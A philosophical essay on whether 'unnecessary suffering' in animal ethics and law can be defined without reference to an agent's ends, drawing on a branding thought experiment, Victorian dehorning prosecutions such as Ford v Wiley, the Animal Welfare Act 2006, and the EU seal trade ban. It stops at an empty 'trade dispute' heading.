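# Can necessary suffering be defined independently of an agent's goals?

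## What it means to call suffering necessary

Lawmakers, research committees and moral philosophers use the standard of unnecessary suffering to separate the pain people may cause from the pain they may not. It appears in animal welfare statutes, the rules for experiments and the law of war. Hardly anyone disputes the principle behind it, that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong. Jarvis-Campbell (2025) writes in *Is Veganism Not Good Enough?* that even philosophers who think animals have no rights would probably accept the principle, since it explains why kicking a cat on a whim is wrong. Hurnik and Lehman (1982) argue in *Unnecessary suffering* that anyone who denies it must hold that people may do whatever they like with animals.

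People who agree that unnecessary suffering should be avoided can still disagree about which suffering is unnecessary. In *Avoiding unnecessary suffering*, Köllen and Schneeberger (2023) reviewed the main schools of animal ethics and concluded that most could endorse the principle as a minimum standard for the livestock industry, with each school deciding for itself what counts as necessary. Their advice to meat companies ranges from slowing slaughter lines to adding plant-based products to leaving the animal business altogether, and a manager who took any of these steps could claim to be avoiding unnecessary suffering. The legal scholar Gary Francione refused to sign the Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation for much the same reason. He explains in *Why I Did Not Sign the Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation* that the signatories condemned "unnecessary harm and violence" but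 were not all vegans, so he could not tell what they meant by "unnecessary".

The same problem arises in law. Lundmark, Berg and Röcklinsberg (2013) found in *"Unnecessary suffering" as a concept in animal welfare legislation and standards* that many animal welfare laws aim to prevent unnecessary suffering without clearly distinguishing it from necessary suffering. In February 2026, two British charities wrote to the government about the country's main animal welfare statute. They complained, among other things, of an "overly permissive interpretation" of "unnecessary suffering", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Putting Animals Back into the Animal Welfare Act* (2026).

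### The missing term

"Necessary" is short for "necessary for" something, which the principle leaves unspecified. Once it is specified, necessity becomes a relation between the suffering an act causes, an end (what the agent is trying to bring about) and an option set (the actions available to the agent). An act's suffering is necessary for end E, given option set O, if the act achieves E and no act in O achieves E with less suffering.

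Let s(a) be the suffering that act a causes, and let m(E, O) be the smallest amount of suffering caused by any act in O that achieves E. If a achieves E, the suffering it causes is necessary when s(a) = m(E, O). When s(a) is larger, the excess, s(a) − m(E, O), is gratuitous, or unnecessary. One act can cause both kinds of suffering, as when a surgeon makes a longer cut than the operation needs.

Adding an option to the set O can only lower the minimum suffering m or leave it unchanged. A new painkiller may therefore make previously necessary suffering gratuitous, but no invention can make gratuitous suffering necessary. The more requirements an agent includes in the end E, the fewer acts achieve it, so m rises or stays the same. An agent can therefore make their conduct count as necessary by describing the end more narrowly.

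The definition simplifies by putting all suffering on a single scale and treating success as all or nothing, although real methods differ in how likely they are to work.

When everybody agrees on a goal, people may not notice that calling suffering necessary leaves the goal unstated. Edwards (1984), in *Pain and the Ethics of Pain Management*, argued that clinicians have a duty not to inflict more pain than effective diagnosis and treatment require. Few readers would ask what the pain is necessary for, since the goals of medicine are so familiar. The question becomes pressing when people disagree about the goals.

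### One burn and three ends

Suppose a steer in a remote pasture has a bleeding wound on its flank, and no anaesthetic is available. A person can press a hot iron to the wound, punch a tag through the steer's ear, or leave the steer alone. Suppose also that the pain caused by each act itself is 10, 1 and 0 respectively (the numbers are invented). The person chooses the iron. Whoever holds the iron, the burn will close the wound, leave a permanent mark and hurt a great deal.

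The goal can vary. A vet may want to stop the steer's bleeding, a rancher who hasn't noticed the wound may want to mark the steer as his property, and a sadist may want to hurt it as badly as he can.

| Who holds the iron | End | Options that achieve it | Least suffering for that end | Gratuitous part of the burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vet | Stop the bleeding | Iron | 10 | 0 |
| Rancher | Mark the steer | Iron, ear tag | 1 | 9 |
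| Sadist | Hurt the steer as much as possible | Iron | 10 | 0 |

The steer feels the same thing in every row, yet only the rancher, who bears the animal no ill will, counts as having caused gratuitous suffering. The sadist is classified the same way as the vet. The rancher can easily change his own result by saying that he wants a mark no thief can cut out. The ear tag then no longer achieves his goal, and all ten units become necessary.

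The sadist trivially passes the least-harmful-means test, which requires that no available alternative achieve the end with less suffering. The vet's burn serves its end causally, by stopping the bleeding, so it would have been gratuitous if the bag had held a dressing that could do the same. The sadist's end includes the steer's suffering, so an act that hurts the steer less doesn't achieve it, and if he had a crueller instrument, his end would require him to use it.

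Legislators already write rules that make the legality of an injury depend on its purpose. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which the two charities were complaining about, covers England and Wales and makes it an offence to interfere with an animal's sensitive tissues or bone structure, except for medical treatment. Docking a puppy's tail is normally an offence too, but not if the puppy is at most five days old and a vet has certified that it is likely to become a working dog, for instance in law enforcement, emergency rescue or the lawful shooting of animals. The same cut could therefore be legal for one puppy and illegal for another from the same litter because their owners have different plans for them.

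### Unnecessary ends and unnecessary means

Weir (1991), in *Unnecessary Pain, Nutrition, and Vegetarianism*, distinguishes two senses of "unnecessary" that fit the rancher and the sadist. The end may be unnecessary, which makes all the pain inflicted to achieve it unnecessary too. Or the end may be necessary but the means unnecessary, because another means is available. If marking cattle is a necessary end, the rancher's burn is an unnecessary means to it, whereas the objection to the sadist has to be about his end.

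"Unnecessary" changes meaning when we apply it to ends instead of means. Calling a means unnecessary is a claim about the available options, and we can check it by looking for alternatives. When we call an end unnecessary, we have to ask again what it would be necessary for. The rancher needs the mark to recover strays, he needs the strays for his income, and he needs the income to feed his family. This chain eventually stops at an end that serves no further end. Calling that end necessary can only mean that it is worth pursuing or that morality requires it, and looking for alternatives won't settle whether either is true.

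Hurnik and Lehman argued that deciding whether a given instance of suffering is necessary means considering how serious the purpose is and how far the suffering was avoidable, together with practical matters such as costs and the resources available to a community. Resources are easy to count as part of what determines an agent's options. A herder who has no anaesthetic has fewer options than one who does, and a judge can allow for that without deferring to what either of them wants. Costs are harder to classify. A rancher who could buy anaesthetic but thinks it too expensive still has the option. It is ruled out only if his goal is to mark the herd cheaply, but then saving money is part of his goal, and someone has to judge how serious a purpose that is.

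The philosopher Stephen Clark argued that a test of necessity cannot rely on avoidability alone and must also consider how serious the purpose is. *The Pretext of "Necessary Suffering"* (1977), an excerpt from his book *The Moral Status of Animals*, starts from the observation that people usually work out what is necessary within activities they never question. (Francione later criticized the law on similar grounds, in a critique concerning animals as property.) Used this way, the principle against unnecessary suffering seems to rule out only technical incompetence. Clark then argues that if any end will do, the principle fails to rule out even that. A careless farmer can declare that his end, E, is to run the farm with as little care as possible, and some suffering among his animals is then necessary to E.

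Clark concludes that the ends must "be of some weight", or the principle is "entirely meaningless". His examples of ends without weight include impressing a friend by torture, satisfying a minor whim for a food whose production involves enormous suffering, and saving oneself the trouble of taking care. Michael Allen Fox, who had once defended animal experiments, later made a related complaint in *On the "Necessary Suffering" of Nonhuman Animals*, where he called it circular to infer from a chosen end that suffering is necessary.

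"Entirely meaningless" is a slight exaggeration. Even with no limit on ends, the principle would forbid roughness that doesn't even serve a farmer's laziness, such as driving frightened cattle through a gate so narrow that it takes him all morning. Clark knew of such cases, and remarks that inattention to animals often blinds people to their own profit. But the principle would then forbid only inefficiency, which a farmer has reasons to avoid whether or not he cares about cattle. Clark is still right that a principle meant to protect animals needs some restriction on ends.

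His argument doesn't settle what the restriction should be. Clark thought that eating meat in a society with plenty of plants to eat was mere addiction, and that anyone who took the principle seriously had to become at least a vegetarian. But Christine Korsgaard observes in *Human beings and the other animals* that people have traditionally accepted nearly any reason for hurting animals "short of malicious enjoyment". Jarvis-Campbell cites some philosophers who hold that the pleasure of eating meat is not a trivial interest. Nearly everyone agrees that "some weight" rules out sadism, but they disagree about what else it rules out.

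Clark also argues that even readers who give weight to eating meat cannot call the distress of factory farming necessary, because people could eat less meat and get it from animals kept in better conditions. The distress is necessary only for eating meat in present quantities and without attention to the animals' well-being, which he takes as a reason to change the habit. He is resisting a narrowing of the goal from eating, to eating meat, to eating this much meat produced in this way.

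Jarvis-Campbell discusses the animals killed by harvesters and pesticides in industrial crop farming. Whether their deaths are necessary can depend on how the end is described. They are not necessary for nutritious food, because less harmful farms can grow it. They are probably not necessary for enough food to feed everyone, because a large share of present crops goes to farm animals. But he thinks they are plausibly necessary for *cheap* food, given the technology and politics of the near future, and that this end is worth the harm because more expensive food would make life much worse for people with little money. He considers the objection that factory farmers could offer the same excuse, and replies that industrial crops already supply cheap food without the additional harm. This reply works as long as the end is cheap food. If the end is cheap meat, factory farming may be necessary,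 and the dispute is then about whether cheap meat should be counted as a separate end.

### What the verdict might be independent of

A definition of necessary suffering could be independent of an agent's goals in several senses. In the most modest sense, whether suffering counts as necessary doesn't depend on what the person inflicting it wants. From here on, "agent-independent" has this meaning.

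Jarvis-Campbell revises an earlier definition of necessary harm so that it no longer depends on the agent's motive. The philosopher Cheryl Abbate had proposed that a harm is morally necessary if someone causes it for the sake of an end that is worth the harm, and if that end can't be achieved without an activity that produces the harm. Jarvis-Campbell offers a counterexample in which a prison guard locks up a violent prisoner purely to avoid a reprimand from the warden. Avoiding a reprimand isn't worth the harm to the prisoner, so the harm is unnecessary under Abbate's definition, yet most people would say that locking the prisoner up was necessary to protect others. Jarvis-Campbell therefore requires only that there be *some* end for which a person might cause the harm and that would be worth it.

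Applied to the steer, this makes the burn necessary in all three rows, including the sadist's, assuming that saving the animal from bleeding is worth the pain. The burn closes the wound, and nothing else in the option set does. If the steer had been healthy, nothing would have justified the sadist's burn. Judging the suffering is separate from judging the person, so the burn can be necessary even though the man who enjoyed it is vicious.

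Jarvis-Campbell sees that dropping the motive opens a loophole. A man who loves kicking cats could appeal to the end of making all people as happy as possible. Kicking cats makes him happier, he could argue, and he is one of those people, so the end is worth the harm to a few cats. The reply is to compare what can be achieved with the harm and without it. Everyone except the kicker could be as happy as possible with no cats kicked, so the kicking adds only his own slight extra happiness, which isn't worth the harm. This is a good reply, but it requires more of a theory of value than Clark's "some weight" did, because someone now has to judge how much the difference between two outcomes is worth.

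A stronger requirement is that the verdict not depend on anyone's goals. Suppose a court used an opinion poll to decide which ends can justify suffering. A lone sadist's desire to cause pain would not make the suffering necessary, so the verdict would be independent of the agent's goals. But if most people in the town were sadists, the court would have to accept their desire as a justification. A definition independent of everyone's goals would have to rest on something that is true whether or not anybody cares about it, for example that relieving pain is good in itself.

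That example raises the question of whether the verdict can also be independent of a thick theory of ends, which is a substantive account of which ends are worth pursuing and how much each is worth. A thin theory requires only that an agent's ends be consistent and the means efficient, so a sadist can satisfy it. The claim that relieving pain is good in itself doesn't depend on anyone's goals, but it belongs to a thick theory. The bare relation between an act, an end and an option set needs no thick theory, but because it doesn't specify which ends are worthwhile, its verdict depends on the agent's goals. The opinion poll needs no theory of worth either, and it avoids depending on the individual agent's goals only by using the majority's.

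Jarvis-Campbell considers it an advantage that his definition leaves "worth the cost" open. A utilitarian can read it as producing the most well-being overall, while a strict deontologist may say that no end is worth breaking certain moral rules. He expects both to agree that kicking a cat for fun isn't worth the cost. They probably would, though the utilitarian's agreement depends on the kicker's pleasure being smaller than the cat's pain. On harder cases they will disagree, and the definition can't settle the disagreement because the verdict depends on what each of them takes "worth the cost" to mean.

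### Five proposals and how to test them

Philosophers and lawmakers have tried to define "necessary" in five main ways. Under a legitimate-purpose test, suffering can be necessary only if it serves a permitted kind of end. Under a least-harmful-means test, which places no limits on the end, suffering is unnecessary if a less harmful method would achieve the same end. A proportionality test requires that the suffering not be excessive relative to the value of the end, which calls for an exchange rate between suffering and benefit. A baseline sets a fixed level of suffering or treatment above which suffering counts as unnecessary, whatever the agent wants. The Kantian ban on treating a being merely as a means forbids using it for one's ends while ignoring its standing as an end in itself. Immanuel Kant reserved that standing for human beings, but Köllen and Schneeberger report that Korsgaard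 extends it to all animals.

The Animal Welfare Act 2006 includes versions of four of these. A court deciding whether suffering was unnecessary must consider whether the defendant could reasonably have avoided or reduced it, whether the purpose was legitimate, whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose, and whether the conduct was that of a "reasonably competent and humane person", which serves as a kind of baseline. The court must also consider compliance with any relevant law, licence or code of practice. According to the government's explanatory notes, the court should weigh these considerations against each other as appropriate. The notes give the example of a police horse that suffers during riot control, where a court may well find the suffering necessary to protect people or property. Neither the Act nor the notes on this section assign numerical weights to the considerations.

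We can test each proposal separately on the pasture example by keeping the suffering and the options the same, changing the end, and checking whether the verdict changes. Under the bare relation, the suffering caused by the iron was necessary for the vet's end, gratuitous for the rancher's, and necessary again for the sadist's. If a proposal keeps the verdict fixed, or lets it change only between ends that someone has approved beforehand, then something besides the end constrains the verdict. That constraint may or may not be a thick theory of ends.

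## Dehorning cattle: only some purposes can justify pain

In October 1888 Jeremiah Cozens Wiley, a farmer at Little Plumstead in Norfolk, had his men saw the horns off 32 oxen. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals prosecuted him and three of his servants. A shorthand writer recorded the hearing in *Is the Irish practice of dishorning cattle an act of cruelty?* ("dishorning" was the usual Victorian term for dehorning). The local magistrates acquitted Wiley because, according to an 1889 newspaper article, *Dishorning Cattle*, he honestly believed the operation was good for the animals and the public. The prosecutor appealed, and two senior judges, Lord Coleridge and Mr Justice Hawkins, used the case to explain when a purpose can justify an animal's pain.

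The 1849 statute then in force made it an offence to "cruelly" ill-treat, abuse or torture an animal. Earlier judges had taken cruelty to mean unnecessary abuse. Nobody at the hearing denied that the oxen had suffered, so the court had to decide whether any of Wiley's aims could make their suffering necessary.

### The operation and the reasons for it

The judgments in *Ford v. Wiley* (1889), a Queen's Bench Division case, describe the operation. Wiley's men drove each animal between two wagons, put a plank behind it and fixed its head between two oak posts. Two men held the head while a third cut through the horns with a common saw, as close to the skull as the blade would go. One of the men, Feek, said that you could have heard the animals a mile off, and that he had told Wiley he would never do it again. Some of the cattle had holes in their heads big enough for a thumb. Three were still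 discharging pus after 25 days.

About a dozen veterinary surgeons gave evidence for the prosecution. Professor Walley, who had studied dehorning for fourteen years, compared it to cutting through the quick of a man's finger and said that the pain would last a fortnight or more. Frederick Last, who had treated cattle in Norfolk for 35 years, said that two years old was a bad age for dehorning, because by then the base of the horn had more flesh and blood vessels. Both men recommended "tipping", which removes only the last two inches or so of the horn, and said that in their experience it had always stopped animals from butting.

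Wiley's side said that cattle without horns grazed better, fattened faster, were quieter and couldn't gore each other. More of them also fitted into a yard or a railway truck, and each sold for one or two pounds more. His witnesses added that no other known method would achieve all this. The prosecution's vets suggested that the higher price came from sawing off the horns because this could hide an animal's coarse breeding or age from the buyer. In Last's view, only the owner benefited, not the cattle or the public.

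### What the English judges required

Coleridge and Hawkins held that Wiley should have been convicted. Under their test, the person causing the pain must have a legitimate aim, must have no less painful way of achieving it, and must not cause pain out of proportion to the aim's importance. Coleridge explicitly denied that suffering is necessary just because the effect of an operation "cannot be otherwise secured". Hawkins added that a person should give up an aim when the suffering far outweighs it.

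Wiley failed the test however he described his aim, but the reason depended on the description. If he wanted to stop his cattle goring each other, tipping their horns would have prevented it with little pain. If he wanted hornless cattle, he could have bought naturally hornless ones, which cost slightly more. If he wanted hornless cattle without paying the extra, sawing may have been the only way, and the judges could convict him only by deciding that the saving wasn't worth the pain.

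The judges also needed a way to identify legitimate aims. Coleridge counted as necessary whatever an animal requires to "attain its full development or be fitted for its ordinary use". Hawkins referred to the role for which the animal is designed "by common consent". On these grounds they accepted breaking in horses and at least some castration, which Coleridge thought necessary because people in England could not otherwise keep horses and bulls. An extra forty shillings a head did not make dehorning necessary, because it was only "convenient or profitable".

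These formulas depend on what people in general want, not on what Wiley wanted. The ordinary use of an ox is as food, which is people's purpose and not the ox's. The judges didn't rule out profit itself, since the farmers whose castrations they accepted also kept animals for money. They distinguished what made it possible to keep an animal for its usual purpose from what made doing so slightly more profitable. Hawkins illustrated the difference by asking what people would say of a man who sewed up his sheep's eyelids to make the sheep fatten faster.

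### Why other judges acquitted

An Irish court condemned dehorning in *Brady v McArgle* (1884), but another cleared it a year later in *Callaghan v Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals*. Scottish judges cleared it in *Renton v Wilson* (1888) and *Todrick v Wilson* (1891), and five Irish judges did the same in *R v McDonagh* in May 1891.

Coleridge suspected that the courts that had acquitted before 1889 hadn't heard all the facts. Chief Justice Morris had called the pain "very temporary" in *Callaghan*, and Coleridge doubted he would have said so if he had heard the Norfolk evidence. The Irish Attorney General also pointed out the difference in evidence. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he told the Commons in April 1890 that he wanted an Irish court to decide the question on "full and satisfactory evidence", and that he had asked the police to look for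 a suitable case.

This explains only part of the disagreement. Hawkins, who sat with Coleridge, said the facts and arguments in *Callaghan* were substantially the same as those before him. He also observed that the judges in *Renton* hadn't based their acquittal on the operation being painless.

The facts about goring and how to prevent it do help to explain *Todrick*. The accused, a cattle dealer named George Wilson, had dehorned 32 oxen at a farm in North Berwick. According to the High Court of Justiciary's *Todrick v Wilson*, the cattlemen had complained that the animals were injuring each other and keeping each other from their food. Wilson sawed off each horn in a few seconds and put balsam on the wound. Some of the cattle later became feverish and evidently suffered considerable pain, though they eventually gained weight and thrived. Hawkins, by contrast, had complained about farmers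 who dehorned whole herds in case one animal later caused trouble.

The appeal judges sent the case back to ask the local judge what he had concluded about the alternatives. He replied that dehorning troublesome cattle was for the animals' own benefit, and that neither partial dehorning nor wooden balls on the horn tips worked as well. On those findings, Wilson had a better purpose than Wiley and worse alternatives. An English court might also have acquitted him, although it could also have asked why he had to feed troublesome cattle together in an open yard. Prosecution witnesses dealt with the problem by separating vicious animals from weak ones.

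*Renton* and *Callaghan* are harder to reconcile with the English decision. In *Renton*, Lord Young said that the law did not interfere with farmers pursuing their own affairs to the best of their judgment, which comes close to accepting any end the farmer chooses. Lord McLaren relied on the custom of the district and on the farmers' "rational purpose". In *Callaghan*, Mr Justice Murphy held that the pain was not unnecessary if it allowed owners to get their cattle ready for slaughter faster or more cheaply. Hawkins considered the same saving and thought it obviously too small to justify the pain. He and Murphy disagreed about the worth of the purpose, which more veterinary evidence would not have settled.

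The Scottish statute may also have made acquittal easier. The *Act for the more effectual prevention of cruelty to animals in Scotland* (1850) describes the offence in much the same words as the English Act, but its preamble states the aim of preventing "wanton Cruelty". Wilson's lawyers argued that his operation was not wanton. If only wanton cruelty is forbidden, almost any sensible purpose, however slight, is a defence.

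A week after the Irish judgment of May 1891, a Norfolk MP asked the government to make the law uniform across the United Kingdom. According to Hansard, Henry Chaplin, the minister for agriculture, asked in reply, "uniform in which direction?" He wasn't willing to legalise an operation that seemed to cause excruciating pain, but he wondered about permitting it on calves up to about six months old, whose horns he believed came off without much difficulty or pain.

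Chaplin's suggestion would have let farmers have hornless cattle without anyone deciding how much hornless cattle were worth. Twenty years later, a correspondent made a similar proposal in The Spectator's *A Genuine Irish Grievance* (1911). He complained that Irish farmers were still using the saw, although the Irish agricultural department had recommended since 1902 that they rub caustic potash on the horn roots of calves a few days old. He described this method as painless and thought that few farmers would take the trouble to buy a stick of potash. If he was right about the potash, the sawing was unnecessary even for a farmer who had every reason to want hornless cattle.

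### Where the 2006 Act refers to ends

Parliament replaced the English law of 1849 with the Protection of Animals Act 1911. Bates (2002), in *Detailed Discussion of the Offences of Cruelty to Domestic and Captive Animals*, notes that lawyers regarded even that Act as a consolidation of nineteenth-century statutes. Section 4 of the *Animal Welfare Act 2006* now governs unnecessary suffering, and the government's explanatory notes present it as a simpler version of the 1911 protection. The five considerations in section 4(3) involve purposes in different ways.

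| Paragraph | What the court considers | How the end comes in |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Whether the defendant could reasonably have avoided or reduced the suffering | Not mentioned, but the court must assume one |
| (b) | Whether the conduct complied with a relevant law, licence or code of practice | The authors of the rules have already accepted one |
| (c) | Whether the conduct had a legitimate purpose | The court judges the end itself |
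| (d) | Whether the suffering was proportionate to the purpose | The court judges how much the end is worth |
| (e) | Whether the conduct was that of a reasonably competent and humane person | Not mentioned, but a humane person has views about ends |

Only paragraphs (c) and (d) mention purposes, but a court can't apply the other three without assuming some purpose. Wiley could have avoided all the suffering by leaving the horns alone, so paragraph (a) leaves room for his defence only if the court first accepts some reason for removing them. The competent and humane person in paragraph (e) might saw off a diseased horn but wouldn't do it to disguise the animal's age. According to the notes, suffering that inevitably occurs in complying with regulations or a code wouldn't normally be an offence, so under paragraph (b) a court can accept a purpose because a regulator has accepted it.

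Parliament defined a legitimate purpose in paragraph (c) by giving examples: benefiting the animal, and protecting a person, property or another animal. All of them involve helping or protecting someone or something. The words "such as" leave the list open, and the notes mention "legitimate pest control activities" without explaining what makes them legitimate. The list neither includes nor excludes food, sport or profit, so a judge deciding on an unlisted purpose must work out what the listed ones have in common and whether it matters.

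In the pasture example, the vet who burns the steer's wound to stop the bleeding is benefiting the animal. The rancher could say that his brand protects property because it helps him recover stolen cattle, but he would still have to explain why an ear tag wouldn't do. The sadist's purpose is unlike any on the list.

Paragraph (c) concerns the purpose of the conduct, which most naturally means the defendant's actual purpose. So if the sadist burned a bleeding steer and happened to save its life, paragraph (c) would count against him, but not against the vet who did the same thing. On this reading, the verdict on the same suffering still varies with the agent's goals, but only through whether those goals are on a list that the agent didn't write. Jarvis-Campbell's definition, by contrast, doesn't depend on motive.

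### The problem of circularity

Statutes and judgments can settle which purposes are lawful. The corresponding proposal in ethics is that only morally permissible ends can make suffering necessary. It seems to answer Clark's complaint that the principle against unnecessary suffering means nothing if any end will do. It also looks circular, because people often decide whether an end is permissible by looking at the suffering it involves. Suppose that someone holds all of the following:

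1. Causing suffering is wrong if the suffering is unnecessary, and not otherwise.
2. Suffering is necessary if it serves a permissible end and no less harmful means would achieve that end, and not otherwise.
3. An end is permissible if pursuing it causes no wrongful suffering, and not otherwise.

Suppose a farmer wants hornless cattle and has only a saw. If sawing off the horns is wrong, then his end is impermissible by the third claim, the suffering is unnecessary by the second, and the sawing is wrong by the first. If the sawing isn't wrong, then his end is permissible, the suffering is necessary, and the sawing isn't wrong. Either way, we only get back what we assumed, so Lord Young and Mr Justice Hawkins could each accept all three claims without changing his view of dehorning.

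If the farmer could also dehorn the cattle painlessly with a stick of caustic potash, the suffering from the saw is unnecessary whether or not his end is permissible. The three claims therefore rule out exactly what the least-harmful-means test rules out, so restricting the ends to permissible ones makes no difference.

We can avoid this problem by rejecting the third claim and judging ends on grounds that don't depend on the suffering in dispute. One method is to imagine that the agent could achieve the end without causing any suffering, and ask whether anything would still be wrong with it. Cattle can be born without horns, and nobody objects to a farmer who wants a herd of them. But a dealer who could painlessly disguise old cattle as young ones would still be cheating the buyer, so we can reject the dealer's end without considering the pain of dehorning.

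This method also excludes the sadist in the earlier example. He wants the steer to suffer, and no painless version of that end exists. Although we reject his end because of the suffering, our reasoning isn't circular, because we don't need to know whether the pain is necessary. We need only see that he wants it for its own sake and hold that an animal's pain isn't worth having for its own sake.

That view is a claim about which ends are worth pursuing, though a very modest one. A purely formal alternative, such as the rule that suffering can never justify itself, would exclude the sadist without ranking any ends, but it would also exclude a judge who imprisons a murderer because he thinks murderers deserve to suffer. Many people consider such punishment legitimate, and Coleridge listed punishment among the familiar justifications for inflicting pain. Anyone who wants to allow the judge's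 end and forbid the sadist's has to explain what makes deserved suffering different, and a formal rule can't do that.

Trivial ends are a bigger problem, because most of them are innocent. Hawkins discussed an earlier case, *Murphy v Manning*, in which a man had cut off a cock's comb, partly so that it could win prizes. There is nothing wrong with wanting to win a poultry prize, or with wanting horses to look fashionable, the reason some owners docked their tails. Leaving aside the possible deception, there was also nothing wrong with Wiley wanting to sell his cattle for an extra thirty shillings. If the test only rules out immoral ends, the suffering of all these animals counts as necessary when no gentler method is available.

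The sadist can redescribe his purpose in the same way. He may say that he wants enjoyment, and that burning steers happens to be the only thing he enjoys. There would be nothing wrong with enjoyment if he could get it painlessly, so his new description passes the screen that his old one failed.

To exclude these ends, we have to require that an end be important as well as innocent. But importance comes in degrees. Stopping an ox from goring its neighbour may be important enough to justify tipping its horns but not sawing them off at the skull. A list of legitimate purposes couldn't distinguish these cases, because the purpose is the same in both. We would have to weigh the importance of the purpose against the amount of pain, as Hawkins did when he wrote that one object may justify more pain than another. The legitimate-purpose test then becomes a proportionality test, which requires someone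 to judge how much different ends are worth.

### Pleasure, profit and what society values

Some philosophers have hoped to settle questions about animals without taking sides between theories of rights and utilitarianism. They argue that, given a suitable account of "unnecessary", the principle that it is wrong to cause unnecessary suffering is enough to condemn much of what people do to animals for food, research and entertainment. But that account has to explain why a farmer's convenience or a diner's pleasure isn't a good enough purpose, and Lord Young could have accepted the principle while rejecting the explanation.

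The South African legal scholar David Bilchitz, in *When is animal suffering ‘necessary’?* (2012), tries to derive the restriction on ends from the law itself. South Africa's Animal Protection Act of 1962 also forbids unnecessary suffering, and Bilchitz proposes that courts apply this ban in two steps. They should first check that the objective is significant. They should then ask whether the means would achieve it, whether an alternative would cause less suffering, and whether the harm is proportionate.

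He first rules out suffering inflicted for pleasure or profit alone. If pleasure were enough, he argues, a court could hardly convict anybody of cruelty. As for profit, other parts of the Act forbid exposing an animal to attack by other animals and working one that is too diseased or injured. These bans would make little sense if an owner's profit could justify the suffering.

This argument has the advantage of not relying on a judge's private opinions about the good life, but it proves less than Bilchitz needs. The ban on dog fights shows that profit doesn't justify making dogs maul each other, but it leaves open whether profit can justify milder pain, such as the brief pain of an ear tag. A lawmaker who thought profit was a legitimate but minor purpose could have passed the same bans.

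Bilchitz accepts that a court has to make value judgments. Francione had objected that the law lets people hurt animals for unnecessary purposes, such as eating meat. Bilchitz replies that "necessary" here has to mean morally necessary, since a fact about what the body requires doesn't determine what anyone should do. Deciding whether a purpose is morally necessary then takes a "substantive normative enquiry" into whether it is important enough to justify the harm.

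He also expects judges to consider public opinion in that enquiry. They are "highly unlikely", he writes, to reject purposes that most of society considers important, such as eating meat or advancing science through animal experiments. He concedes this although he thinks that people can live well without meat, and that a purpose may be socially accepted but lack objective worth. The concession is hard to reconcile with his first step, which says that one man's pleasure or profit can't justify an animal's suffering. If people don't need meat, much of their attachment to it must come from pleasure and habit, so pleasure seems to become an acceptable justification once enough people share it.

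This is probably right as a prediction about judges, but as a definition of necessary suffering it replaces the agent's goals with the majority's, like the opinion poll in the town of sadists. Bilchitz sees some benefit in that, because the law can protect animals better as attitudes change. He cites the political theorist Robert Garner, who observes that the public accepted fur and cosmetics testing some thirty years earlier and that many people in the West now frown on both.

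Because Bilchitz concedes so much at the first step, he is stricter at the second, and he doesn't want judges to relax it to match social attitudes. Even if eating meat is a legitimate purpose, people can have eggs and pork without battery cages and sow stalls. Farmers can castrate animals under anaesthetic, and the only reason not to is cost, which he has already excluded as a matter of profit. Following a Canadian constitutional case, he adds that an alternative need only achieve the purpose in a "real and substantial manner". Otherwise a defendant could define his aim so narrowly that only his own method would achieve it.

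In *Todrick*, the local judge found that partial dehorning was less effective than removing the whole horn at stopping cattle from injuring each other, and the court acquitted. With Bilchitz's addition, the court would have had to ask whether partial dehorning was effective enough. He accepts that this involves balancing. When one method achieves more and another hurts less, a judge has to decide how much of the purpose to give up to spare the animal, and that depends on how much the purpose is worth.

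Courts sometimes reject a purpose that people value. A week after the judgment against Wiley, The Spectator hoped that German courts would adopt the same principle and stop farmers from giving geese diseased livers to make foie gras. The Israeli Supreme Court did much the same in 2003, when it struck down the regulations governing the industry. According to Bilchitz, the majority held that foie gras was a luxury, that force-feeding severely harmed the geese, and that neither profit nor the farmers' existing livelihoods could justify it. But if Bilchitz is right that people can live well without meat, beef is also a luxury for most people who eat it, so calling foie gras a luxury doesn't explain why a court should treat the two differently.

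## Seal hunting: the same suffering for subsistence and for trade

Calling foie gras a luxury implies that nobody needs it. One obvious proposal is that need separates the purposes that can justify an animal's pain from those that can't, so suffering is necessary only when it serves a need. This is a version of the legitimate-purpose test that replaces the 2006 Act's list of examples with a principle.

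The European Union adopted a rule much like this for seals in Regulation 1007/2009, which banned the sale of seal products unless they come from hunts that Inuit and other indigenous communities traditionally conduct and that contribute to their subsistence. A Danish shop may therefore sell the skin of a seal shot by an Inuit hunter in Greenland, but not the skin of one shot by a commercial sealer in Newfoundland, even if both animals died in the same way. The ban covers sales, not hunting, so it isn't a ruling on cruelty. But the EU still had to explain why the purpose of a hunt should matter to people who object to what happens to the seals.

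### How the seals die

In a 2007 review, the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on animal welfare, concluded that hunters can kill seals quickly and often do, but found strong evidence that they sometimes fail. Commercial sealers in Canada use rifles and clubs, and are supposed to stun the seal, check that it is unconscious and bleed it before they skin it. A shot from a moving boat at an animal on drifting ice doesn't always kill, and a wounded seal can slip into the water before anyone reaches it. EU lawmakers decided that inspectors couldn't reliably check what sealers did in these conditions, so they banned seal products instead of setting standards for the killing.

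Inuit hunters face the same weather as commercial hunters and also mostly use rifles. Some also set nets, in which seals drown. When EU lawmakers amended the ban in 2015, they acknowledged in the preamble that a genuinely humane killing method couldn't be used consistently in indigenous hunts any more than in others. The 2007 experts had few reliable studies, so nobody could say how the average death compared between the two kinds of hunt.

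The Inuit hunt isn't small, either. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), Greenland's hunters caught more than 90,000 seals a year from 2019 to 2021. Over the four years to 2022, Greenland sent about 42,600 certified sealskins to Denmark.

### Why the EU treated the hunts differently

One justification was that Europeans objected less to Inuit hunts than to commercial ones. According to the European Commission's *Trade in seal products*, hunts that contribute to a community's subsistence "do not raise the same public moral concerns". In its 2023 report, the Commission attributed this claim to the governments and organisations that had spoken for the Inuit when the ban was being drafted. Greenland's fisheries ministry complained that nobody had assessed beforehand what concerned European citizens.

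Even if the claim is true, it is only about people's opinions. People who mind a seal's suffering less when an Inuit hunter causes it may have a good reason, or they may just have a romantic picture of Inuit life. A rule based on their reaction would rest on opinion, like the poll in the town of sadists, even though these people are kinder.

EU lawmakers also appealed to the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. They accepted that sealing was part of the economy, diet, culture and identity of Inuit communities, and that the ban shouldn't damage these. When other countries later challenged the ban, the EU's lawyers added the moral argument that the benefits of Inuit subsistence and cultural survival outweighed the risk of suffering to the seals. This is a claim about proportionality, but the lawyers didn't say how much benefit would justify a given amount of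 suffering.

### The trade dispute

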